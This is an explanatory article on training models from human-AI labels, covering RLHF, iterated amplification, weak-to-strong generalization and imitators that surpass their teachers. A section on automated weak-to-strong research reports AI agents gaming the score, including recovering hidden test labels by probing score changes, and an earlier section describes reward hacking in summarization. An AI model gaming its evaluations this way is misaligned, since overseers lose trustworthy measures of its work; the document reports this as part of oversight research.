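# Training AI on the outputs of people working with AI: how a learner can surpass its human teachers

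## How a training signal can be better than the person behind it

Training on the outputs of people working with AI means training a model on labels, demonstrations or ratings that people produced with the help of other AI models. Researchers pursue it because AI systems increasingly take on work that people find hard to do, or even to check, unaided. It is part of scalable oversight, a field that covers methods for supervising AI on such tasks. Google DeepMind calls the field amplified oversight, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes its aim as using people and AI together to supervise systems that may already outperform human experts.

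If a doctor misses one fracture in ten, a model that perfectly reproduces the doctor's labels will miss the same fractures. But people can also judge a model's outputs, as well as give it examples to copy. And they can have help when they label, so their labels can be better than any of them would have given unaided.

A training signal indicates which of a model's outputs are better during training. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) distinguishes signals by their origin. Sometimes a program can compute the signal, as with the score in a game of Go or a check that a list is in order. When no program can, a person may provide the signal by doing the task as an example or by judging the model's attempt. Some tasks, such as designing a transit system or securing every detail of a large computer network, are too complicated for a person to do or judge as a whole,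 so someone has to build the signal from smaller pieces.

### Copying a demonstration and satisfying a judge

In supervised learning, engineers give a model inputs paired with desired outputs and adjust the model until its own outputs match. If the desired outputs are human demonstrations, the model learns to imitate, and a perfect score means writing what the person would have written, mistakes included. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) notes that such methods, which require the user to already know roughly the best behavior, do not typically lead to strongly superhuman performance.

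Reinforcement learning does not need example outputs to imitate. The model produces an output and receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Nobody has to know beforehand what the best output looks like. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives the reward from human judgments. Since people are far too slow to score every output, developers first train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments.

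OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* shows the procedure at work. The researchers started with posts from the social network Reddit and the short summaries that the posters had written, and trained language models to imitate those summaries. Paid labelers then read pairs of summaries of the same post and picked the better one. From these choices the researchers trained a reward model, which assigns a number *r* to each summary. The gap between two numbers gives the predicted chance that a person prefers summary A to summary B:

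P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two summaries have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred, and if the rewards differ by 2, the higher-scoring summary has about an 88% chance. In the last step, the summarizing model wrote a million summaries and the reward model scored each one. Training shifted the summarizing model toward summaries that scored well, with a penalty for moving too far from where it had started.

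A model of 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) trained this way outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model trained to imitate human-written summaries. Labelers also preferred its summaries to the human-written ones. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the models carried over to news articles without any fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) on news. The advantage over people is modest, since the human-written Reddit summaries were not of the highest quality and part of the advantage came from length. Labelers liked longer summaries, and correcting for this cut their preference for a larger model's summaries from 70% to 65%. Still, the model surpassed the people it had started out imitating, and labelers only had to recognize a better summary for this to happen, without writing one themselves.

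Leike and colleagues describe this as separating learning *what* to achieve, which comes from the user, from learning *how* to achieve it, which the machine works out by trial. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between supervised fine-tuning on instructions and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics or coding problem. Many tasks have no such checker. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note that learned rewards are still proxies for the real objective, and that as tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty, evaluators may need a model's help to find errors.

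### Amplification and distillation

RLHF spreads human judgment over millions of outputs but doesn't improve it. If the labelers can't tell which of two answers is right, the reward model can't learn it from them. Amplification is meant to fix this by giving a person AI help, so that together they produce better answers or judgments than either would alone. This is slow and expensive, because each decision may take many calls to the model and some human time. Distillation then trains a model to produce the same outputs directly.

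The two steps fit into a loop. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a post that summarizes a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, writes it in one line, with H for the person and A for the model:

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

Its example is a personal assistant. H first trains a model to handle emails and schedules roughly as H would. This model has no skill that H lacks, but it runs faster, and H can use many copies at once. So H has one copy schedule the team meetings, another handle the lunch order and another handle the client's budget, then combines their answers into better decisions than H would have made alone. A new model then learns to reproduce those decisions on its own, and H repeats the process with copies of the new model. In 2018 OpenAI tested this process only on toy algorithmic tasks, with a program in place of the person.

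Distillation mostly saves time and money. A perfect copy of the combined system is no better than the original, except that a model may average out random slips over many examples. For the system to keep improving with each round, most of the improvement therefore has to come from amplification, and the person has to keep finding ways to use better helpers to produce better answers. The post lists this as an assumption, along with the requirement that both steps preserve the person's aims.

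### Four sources of gain

The simplest reason a combined system might do better is that it spends more effort. A rater with five minutes per answer will miss things they would find in a day, and a model can do much of that day's reading, searching and rechecking in seconds. Running more copies of the model also adds effort.

Division of labor changes the difficulty of the work as well as its amount. In an example from OpenAI, few people could judge a complete plan for defending a collection of servers and routers. But a person can split the problem into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and ways these might interact, and keep splitting until someone only has to decide whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. This method, called decomposition, works only if a person can find the right pieces and solving them solves the whole problem. It also allows each piece to go to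 whoever is better at it, the person or the AI, though few experiments have tried this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found only three experiments, among more than a hundred, that assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. Their results leaned positive, but three experiments are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Gains can also come from errors that do not coincide. Suppose three raters each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 75% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

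0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.422 + 0.422 = 0.844

If three independent raters are each right 75% of the time, their majority vote is right 84.4% of the time. If the three instead always err on the same questions, the vote is right only 75% of the time, and two of the raters add nothing. Voting lowers accuracy when raters are worse than chance. For example, if three independent raters are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right only 35.2% of the time.

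Real judges fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two judges who wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, where ρ is the correlation between their errors:

rate of shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two judges with error rates of 10% and 5% both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent. If the weaker judge shares all of the better judge's errors, the rate is 5%, ten times as high. Even a correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises the rate from 0.5% to about 2.5%.

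AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their votes with the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' majority vote matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. By a standard statistical measure, the nine votes carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and the three most correlated pairs were each made up of models from different companies. More accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their errors are more correlated. People's errors seem to overlap less. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same questions are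 worth between four and six independent votes, though the estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. This is a reason to keep a person in the system even when the person is no more accurate than the AI.

The remaining source of gain, which RLHF already exploits, is that judging is often easier than producing. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a lot of trial and error, while checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. The margin by which a system judges answers better than it produces them is called the generation-verification gap. Suppose a writer produces a good answer three times in ten but always recognizes one. If the writer makes ten independent attempts and keeps the best, the result will be good 97% of the time, and a model trained on these selected answers learns from far better work than the writer's average. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*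 (2025) offers a related hypothesis for why learning a judge first can beat direct imitation: when the judge is simpler than the behavior being imitated, it takes fewer examples to learn.

Judging an answer is not always easier than producing one. Leike and colleagues assume it is for many tasks, but they exclude yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer amounts to answering the question. They add that judging becomes easier again if the answer must come with an explanation, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to write. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares the gap between judging and producing to the difference between recognizing a fact and recalling it. It cites one test on factual questions that found no gap and another study in which models seemed better at producing answers than at judging them. Whether a person or model judges better than it produces has to be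 measured for each task.

### Three different claims of success

Accounts of human-AI teams often confuse three claims: that the team does better than the person working alone, that it does better than the AI working alone, and that a model trained on the team's output does better than both. Researchers use the term "complementarity" for cases where a team does better than both of its members.

There is good evidence that AI help improves people's work. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and found that people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But the same teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. One set of experiments in their analysis, which used the same design for each task, shows how both can happen. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people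 were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

The experiments may have put the teams at a disadvantage. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 had conditions in which participants were told the correct answer after each case. Teams tended to do better in those conditions, but the evidence is tentative and correlational.

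Studies with newer models have found little or no gain from choosing between human and AI answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that made this choice based on confidence. It scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found more room for improvement. On 3,957 questions, committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. The people were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of all the questions, so an ideal chooser would have scored 78.0%. No practical chooser came close to that, and the best policy in each setup averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. On questions that the AI got wrong, the committees' accuracy was 36.7% without seeing the AI's candidate answers and 20.6% when they saw them. Shi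 and colleagues do not treat this comparison as proof of cause, but people who see the AI's answers may start to make the AI's mistakes.

A developer who used the hotel-review team to label data would be paying people to lower the labels' accuracy from 73% to 69%. But a team's output can still be worth training on even if its answers are no better than the AI's. If the model learns from rewards, the team only has to pick the better of the model's attempts often enough, as the labelers did with summaries. The resulting model may not beat both the person and the original AI. To find out, someone has to train it and test all three on the same tasks.

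### Accuracy and what people want

All these percentages measure agreement with an answer key. A signal can agree with the key more often and still reward something nobody wants. OpenAI's labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models came to write summaries as long as the limit allowed. An assistant that made the labelers more consistent would not have removed that preference, and the reward model might have learned it more exactly.

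Optimization makes the problem worse. As the OpenAI researchers trained harder against the reward model, the algorithm kept pursuing high scores even after they stopped matching human judgment, and people eventually judged the summaries to be worse. One summary turned a polite question about taking up gymnastics at 28 into a garbled, swearing complaint about a man who puts off his hobby. Getting a high score without doing what the signal was meant to reward is called reward hacking, and it is more likely when the judge is easily impressed by what merely looks good.

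AI help can make a judge harder to fool, but it does not settle what the judge should look for. Leike and colleagues explicitly leave aside whose preferences a system should follow and how to weigh different users' preferences against each other. Xu and colleagues argue that judgments about whether a model's behavior fits human intentions still need human grounding, especially in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI thought researchers' labels were a poor standard where people disagree about what a model should do, and proposed hiring labelers from the groups the technology would affect.

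## Models that outperform the people or models they copy

A distilled model can outperform the people or models it imitates, even when they had no help from AI. Anyone who trains a model on the work of a human-AI team needs to know how large this effect is, because part of the apparent benefit of AI help may come from the imitation itself.

### Chess learned from weaker players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used chess to test whether an imitator can beat everyone it imitates. They trained several networks of 50 million parameters on human games from the chess server lichess.org, each only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks learned to predict the next character in games written as lines of text, without being given a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

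The researchers then rated each network by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels. The networks trained on players below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. That is a large gain, since a player rated 1500 can expect about 95% of the points against one rated 1000. The network trained on players below 1500 did not exceed 1500.

The gains depended on how the networks chose their moves. For every position, a network gives each possible move a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how it picks among them. At temperature 1 it draws moves at exactly the learned rates. Lower temperatures favor the likeliest move, usually by this rule, where pᵢ is the learned probability of move i and τ is the temperature:

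chance of playing move i = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

Suppose several players each play the best move 60% of the time and each of four worse moves 10% of the time. A network that copies them perfectly and samples at temperature 1 also plays the best move 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5 its rate rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 90%. Near temperature 0 it almost always plays the most common move, which is the best one. Lowering the temperature in effect takes a vote among the players on each move, which reduces errors just as voting among independent raters does.

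Zhang and colleagues prove that an imitator needs low-temperature sampling to outperform the best expert it copies. In their idealized setting, data is unlimited and every expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any input. Without low-temperature sampling, a perfect imitator matches the experts' average performance, which can't exceed that of the best expert. If three players find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the imitator finds it 60% of the time. Low-temperature sampling lets the imitator outperform the best expert if and only if always choosing the most common answer would.

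Choosing the most common move doesn't help when most players make the same mistake. If 60% of players fall for a trap and the other 40% play the right move, a network that imitates them will play the right move 40% of the time if it samples at temperature 1, but never if it always picks the most common move.

The weaker players' errors seem to have been scattered. Zhang and colleagues had Stockfish evaluate the moves of the network trained on players rated below 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the network's average chance of winning from 37.8% to 39.95%, and the share of its moves matching Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The improvement was concentrated in a few positions, as one would expect if weak players mostly play reasonably but blunder at a critical moment, each in a different way.

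Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity in the data. In positions that came up more than 100 times, the moves varied most among players below 1000 and least among players below 1500. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. The evidence is thin because it comes from only three networks and from positions mostly in the opening and endgame. The two successful networks also stopped at about the same rating, so there may be a limit to how well a network of this size can play without being shown the board.

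Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. In the example above, the best move was already the players' most common choice. Chess programs that search ahead can find moves that nobody in the training data would have played, but this network had no such ability.

### Denoising, selection and generalization

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the chess effect skill denoising and describe two other ways an imitator can outperform its sources, skill selection and skill generalization. To study them, they built a large set of facts about entities with fictional names, so that no pretrained model could have already learned those facts. They then trained a language model on paragraphs about these entities written by simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs.

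Denoising requires the experts to cover the same subjects and make unrelated errors. A model trained on 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. On a typical question, about 20 experts had the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. When the model's answers were sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

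Selection can work even when most people share a misconception, if those who know a subject write more about it than those who don't. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 50% of the time, and a cryptographer has the opposite strengths. On a test divided equally between the two subjects, each scores 70%. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a model that samples from that text scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%, even without lowering the temperature. If both write equally about both subjects, the model scores 70%.

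For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that such a model can beat both only if

average of (r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) > 0

where r is an expert's expected score on a question and g is the share of the training text on that question that the expert wrote. In their experiments, with enough experts who mostly kept to their own fields, the model came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. A developer who collects labels could encourage the same effect by letting labelers skip questions outside their field.

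Generalization applies when no single expert knows the answer but different experts know parts of it that can be combined. For example, one expert may know which country a person was born in, and another which currency that country uses. To name the currency of the person's birthplace, the model has to combine the two facts, which it must have learned to do from other examples. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one expert's field. The model correctly answered 34% of two-step questions that crossed fields, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules. It knew nearly all the single facts, so the difficulty was in combining them. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step, because each step then only required recalling a fact that some expert had supplied.

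These worlds are small and artificial, and real experts' errors are messier. Abreu and colleagues add that their framework does not capture what they call skill discovery. Everything their models got right either appeared in the training text or followed from combining facts that appeared there.

### A strong model with a weak teacher

Voting and selection require many teachers. In 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when a student has a single teacher less capable than itself (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2024). They used a small language model as the teacher to simulate a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves.

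They first trained the small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples, with whatever mistakes it made. Then they trained a much larger pretrained model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with ideal supervision. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the small model and this ceiling that the student covers:

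PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0. The measure can exaggerate small differences. If the ceiling were 62%, a student could reach a PGR of 0.6 by gaining 1.2 points. It also requires correct labels, which would not exist for the tasks that motivate the research.

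Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, a far weaker system from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the teacher was not much smaller, but almost none of it with the smallest teachers.

The results were worst for reward modeling, the task closest to actual practice, in which models predicted people's choices between ChatGPT responses. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF in its simple form may scale poorly to models that surpass people.

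Some simple changes helped, such as rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it did little or even hurt when teacher and student were close in size. On chess puzzles, training a chain of gradually larger models, each on labels from the one before, worked better than training the largest model directly on the smallest model's labels. The chain brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modeling.

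The students copied some of their teacher's errors. They agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, and the copying increased during training, sometimes within the first pass through the data. Larger students agreed with the teacher less than smaller ones did, even though larger networks should be able to memorize arbitrary mistakes more easily.

### What the student brings to the task

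Burns and colleagues attribute the gain to what the student learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. A large pretrained model may already distinguish true statements from false ones, or working code from broken code. The weak labels then only have to indicate which distinction the task is about. If the student can fit most of the labels with a distinction it already has, it is less likely to learn mistakes specific to the teacher.

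In one test that supports this, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to extract correct answers from the large model. The probe was right 72% of the time before the large model was trained on weak labels and 78% afterward. A model fully trained on correct labels reached 82%. Training on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the network.

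In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked how this effect changed during pretraining. They took 154 snapshots of the open model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from different stages of pretraining, and trained each to judge helpfulness or harmlessness using labels from a teacher model with about one billion parameters. The earliest snapshots did not outperform their teacher, but later ones did, and the improvement then leveled off. However, the researchers trained only a final linear layer on top of each frozen network, so the design makes success depend on what the network had learned in pretraining.

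Their mathematical model shows why the improvement stops. After T training steps, leaving aside terms that vanish in very large models, the student's expected error is at most

(1 − c)^T × D₀ + [1 − (1 − c)^T] × D∞

where c is a small positive number, D₀ is a bound on the error with which pretraining leaves the student, and D∞ is a floor. Training moves the bound from D₀ toward D∞. Part of the floor comes from the teacher's systematic bias and grows with its square, so more labels from the same teacher cannot remove it. Without pretraining, the student in this model fails even when it learns from correct labels.

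Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a related result for small two-layer networks. Their strong model starts with a subspace that contains the relevant feature, and the weak labels help it find the exact direction. The number of examples it needs depends on the size of that subspace, not on the size of the much larger input space. The strong model also keeps its other pretrained features if enough of the network is used only for them.

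Other theoretical work shows that a student can beat its teacher without pretraining. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study networks whose first layer is random and whose strength depends only on their width. For certain targets and stopping times, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with no advantage in size or training method. Because this student sees only a limited number of examples, it cannot reproduce its teacher exactly, and it can outperform the teacher if what it fails to reproduce is mostly error. Yao and colleagues accept that pretraining is not the only possible cause and limit their claim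 to language models, where pretraining remains the most plausible main source of the gain.

In all these accounts, the student does better because it copies its teacher imperfectly, and copying more thoroughly can remove the advantage. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a student with seven billion parameters that scored 56.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam and a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters that scored 51.3%. After the student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word or symbol in solutions the student had written, its score fell to about 50%.

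The teacher still had something useful to offer, since reinforcement learning had raised its own score from 28.5% to 51.3%. Feng and colleagues therefore rewarded the student according to what had changed in the teacher:

reward = log(teacher's probability after reinforcement learning) − log(teacher's probability before it)

If reinforcement learning raised the teacher's probability of taking a certain step from 10% to 40%, the student's reward for that step is log 4, or about 1.4, even though the teacher still usually does something else. With this reward and a penalty for moving too far from its starting point, the student's score rose from 56.7% to 63.1%. This teacher had learned from checked answers to mathematics problems, so the changes in its probabilities contained information from outside both models.

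### AI agents take on the problem

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), an experiment in which nine copies of its Claude Opus 4.6 model looked for better ways to train a strong model from weak labels. The agents had a place to run experiments and a forum for sharing results. The teacher and student were open models with 0.5 billion and four billion parameters, and their task was to choose the better of two chat responses. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Within five days, or 800 hours of combined agent time, the agents reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000, which means the student did almost as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

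Several of the agents' methods work by weighing the teacher's labels against the student's own judgment. One, which reached a PGR of 0.78, treats the student's initial opinion as a starting probability and the weak label as evidence of varying reliability. Suppose the student gives response A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B, and the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples of this kind. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

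(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61

so the training label still favors A. The student trains on the revised labels, and the method then re-estimates the teacher's reliability and repeats the process. Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps only the half of the weak labels that best fit the way the student already groups similar examples.

The score of 0.97 probably overstates the achievement. The agents could submit predictions for scoring any number of times, so they could tune their methods to the test questions. The results on new tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 on judging code, still twice the human-tuned methods' score on code. The second method tested reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. When the researchers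 tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems, accuracy rose by half a point, within the noise. They suspect that they drew out the model's own preferences poorly, because they asked it only for a one-letter choice between two responses.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a question was usually correct and had the student choose it, ignoring the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents recovered hidden test labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but only because people were looking for them. The search also needed an answer key to compute the PGR, so it could not run the same way on a task where nobody knows the right answers.

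In a follow-up in August 2026, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 devise training for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on tests of alignment failures such as deception, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is a stricter measure than PGR, since the student may be unable to reach a perfect score. In the same project, 98% of the methods Claude proposed for reducing sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

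### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

If weak labels mainly point a model toward something it has already learned, training should sometimes work without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), using an algorithm that starts with a few randomly labeled examples, such as eight. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability given all the other labels, and fixes contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both being labeled correct. It usually keeps a change if the full set of labels becomes more consistent and easier to predict from one another. The model then trains on the finished set.

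This method worked about as well as training on correct labels for checking mathematical solutions and spotting common misconceptions. It beat training on labels from human crowdworkers for choosing the more helpful and harmless response. The model surpassed people most clearly at guessing which of two blog posts was written by a man. Human annotators were right 60% of the time and the model 80%, the same as with correct labels. The researchers also trained a chat assistant with a reward model trained without human labels. On average it matched a version that relied on the company's own human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

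They also designed a task on which the method had to fail. They pretended to like poems that mention the sun and asked the model to pick the better of two poems without telling it about this preference. It did no better than chance. Nothing in pretraining could reveal what these particular people liked, so the model could learn it only from their labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes the same point from theory, arguing that the supervision in these seemingly unsupervised methods comes from the pretraining data.

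Labels can elicit an ability that a model already has, or they can teach it something new. Eliciting can work with few labels, even if many are wrong, because they only have to identify the right distinction among those the model already makes. When the labels are the model's only source of information, as with the preference for poems about the sun, the model cannot correct their systematic mistakes.

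Labels can also elicit the wrong ability. A model trained on human writing learns both what is true and what people tend to believe. If the labelers make typical human mistakes, predicting what a person would say fits their labels better than predicting what is true. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may predict human judgments very well and may simply reproduce them. Their experiments with small teacher models did not test this properly, because the large models' pretraining data did not include the small models' errors. They also note that many of their tasks may have appeared in some form in the pretraining text, which would make the right answers unusually easy to elicit. An experiment with image models that had learned without labels avoided this second problem, and the students still recovered between 40% and 60% of the gap.

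Because a model can outperform the people it copies, it is harder to show that AI help for labelers produced a better model. Suppose people label a task with 60% accuracy unaided and 75% with an AI assistant, and a model trained on the assisted labels reaches 80%. If the same model also reaches 80% when trained on the unaided labels, the assistant improved the labels without improving the model.

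## Iterated amplification: from Go to questions without a score

The networks that learned chess from weak players outperformed them mainly by avoiding their blunders. To keep improving, a learner needs to learn from moves better than its own. Programs for Go and other board games find such moves through search, playing through many possible continuations before choosing. Iterated amplification applies this idea to questions that have no final score, replacing the search with a person who consults copies of the model.

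### Learning from a search

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call their version of the method expert iteration. It pairs a slow expert (a search program) with a fast apprentice (a neural network that picks a move without looking ahead). In each round, the apprentice plays games against itself, and the expert works out good moves for positions from those games. A new apprentice learns to predict the expert's moves, then guides the expert's next searches, which makes them stronger.

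They tested this on a small board in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Their search simulated 10,000 games before every move. To decide which move to explore next, it gave each possible move *a* a score:

score = average result of *a* so far + bonus for moves tried rarely + w × p(a) / (n(a) + 1)

Here p(a) is the probability the network assigns to move a, n(a) is the number of times the search has already tried it, and w is a fixed weight. The network's probability matters most at the start. After 99 tries the last term has shrunk to a hundredth of its original size, so the search results can outweigh a bad initial estimate.

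A network trained to copy the plain search became about as strong as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. A search guided by the network won 97% of its games against the plain search. The network halved the search's speed, but the extra time explains little of the gain, since doubling the plain search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56%. The full procedure started with no knowledge of Hex strategy and produced a player that beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

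How much an apprentice can improve in a round depends on how much better the expert plays than the old apprentice and how closely the new apprentice matches the expert.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used a similar loop for Go. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as its own teacher. Its network started with random weights and never saw a human game. For each position, the network gives every move a probability p and estimates the likely winner with a number v. A search guided by these outputs runs 1,600 simulations and arrives at better move probabilities, π. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*:

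loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + a penalty for large weights

The number z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The first term trains the network to predict the winner, and the second trains it to favor the same moves as the search.

Silver and colleagues measured the trained network with and without search on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network's rating was 3,055 when it played its most probable move and 5,185 when it used search. A lead of 2,130 points means winning practically every game, so search still improved its play greatly after 40 days of training. The network had also learned much of what earlier searches had found, since even without search its rating was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which had used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

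For comparison, the researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero also came to prefer corner sequences previously unknown to professionals.

In Go, the search may overrate a position, but the game eventually ends, the rules determine who won, and training on the result corrects the network's estimate. If the network learned only from the search's evaluations, both could make the same error and training would reinforce it. A question such as which of two transit plans would serve a city better has no such result, or has one only decades later.

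### Replacing the search with a person

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) kept the loop but removed the outside score. The learner, X, answers questions. The expert is a person, H, who can ask copies of X subquestions before answering. They write the combination of H and these copies as Amplify^H(X).

The only standard for a good answer in this arrangement is the way H splits up questions and combines the answers. To compare two transit plans, H might ask X about the cost of each, the routes each would serve well and the risks of each. H then has to decide how much neglect of a poor neighborhood to accept for a cheaper plan. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn such value judgments along with the facts, because both shape the answers it learns from.

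At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions simple enough to handle alone. X learns to answer those. H can then split slightly harder questions into simple ones that X can answer, and X learns to answer the harder questions too. H and X together remain slightly more capable than X alone, and X keeps learning from their combined answers.

To save the person's time, much as a reward model does in RLHF, the researchers train another model, H', to imitate what H does. Four processes run in parallel:

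1. H answers some questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. H' learns from these records to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H' takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns, by ordinary supervised learning, to give the answers from process 3 directly.

X is thus trained on Amplify^H'(X), a combination of two models, and the person only supplies examples for H'. This saves labor because H' only has to learn how to split a question and combine the answers, which is easier than learning to solve the whole problem. H' has to keep learning, since X's answers change as X improves and H may respond differently to better answers.

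The splitting serves only to generate training data. Once trained, X answers in one go and may use a method that looks nothing like H's. Christiano and colleagues consider this important because splitting an interesting problem into independent pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

### Doubling a permutation

The clearest of their test problems concerns permutations. A permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 64 sends each number to another (or to itself), with no two going to the same place. Writing σ^k(x) means starting at x and applying σ k times. X receives the full list of where σ sends each number and has to answer questions such as "What is σ^40(7)?" H can look up a single application of σ, and splits larger powers by two rules:

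σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

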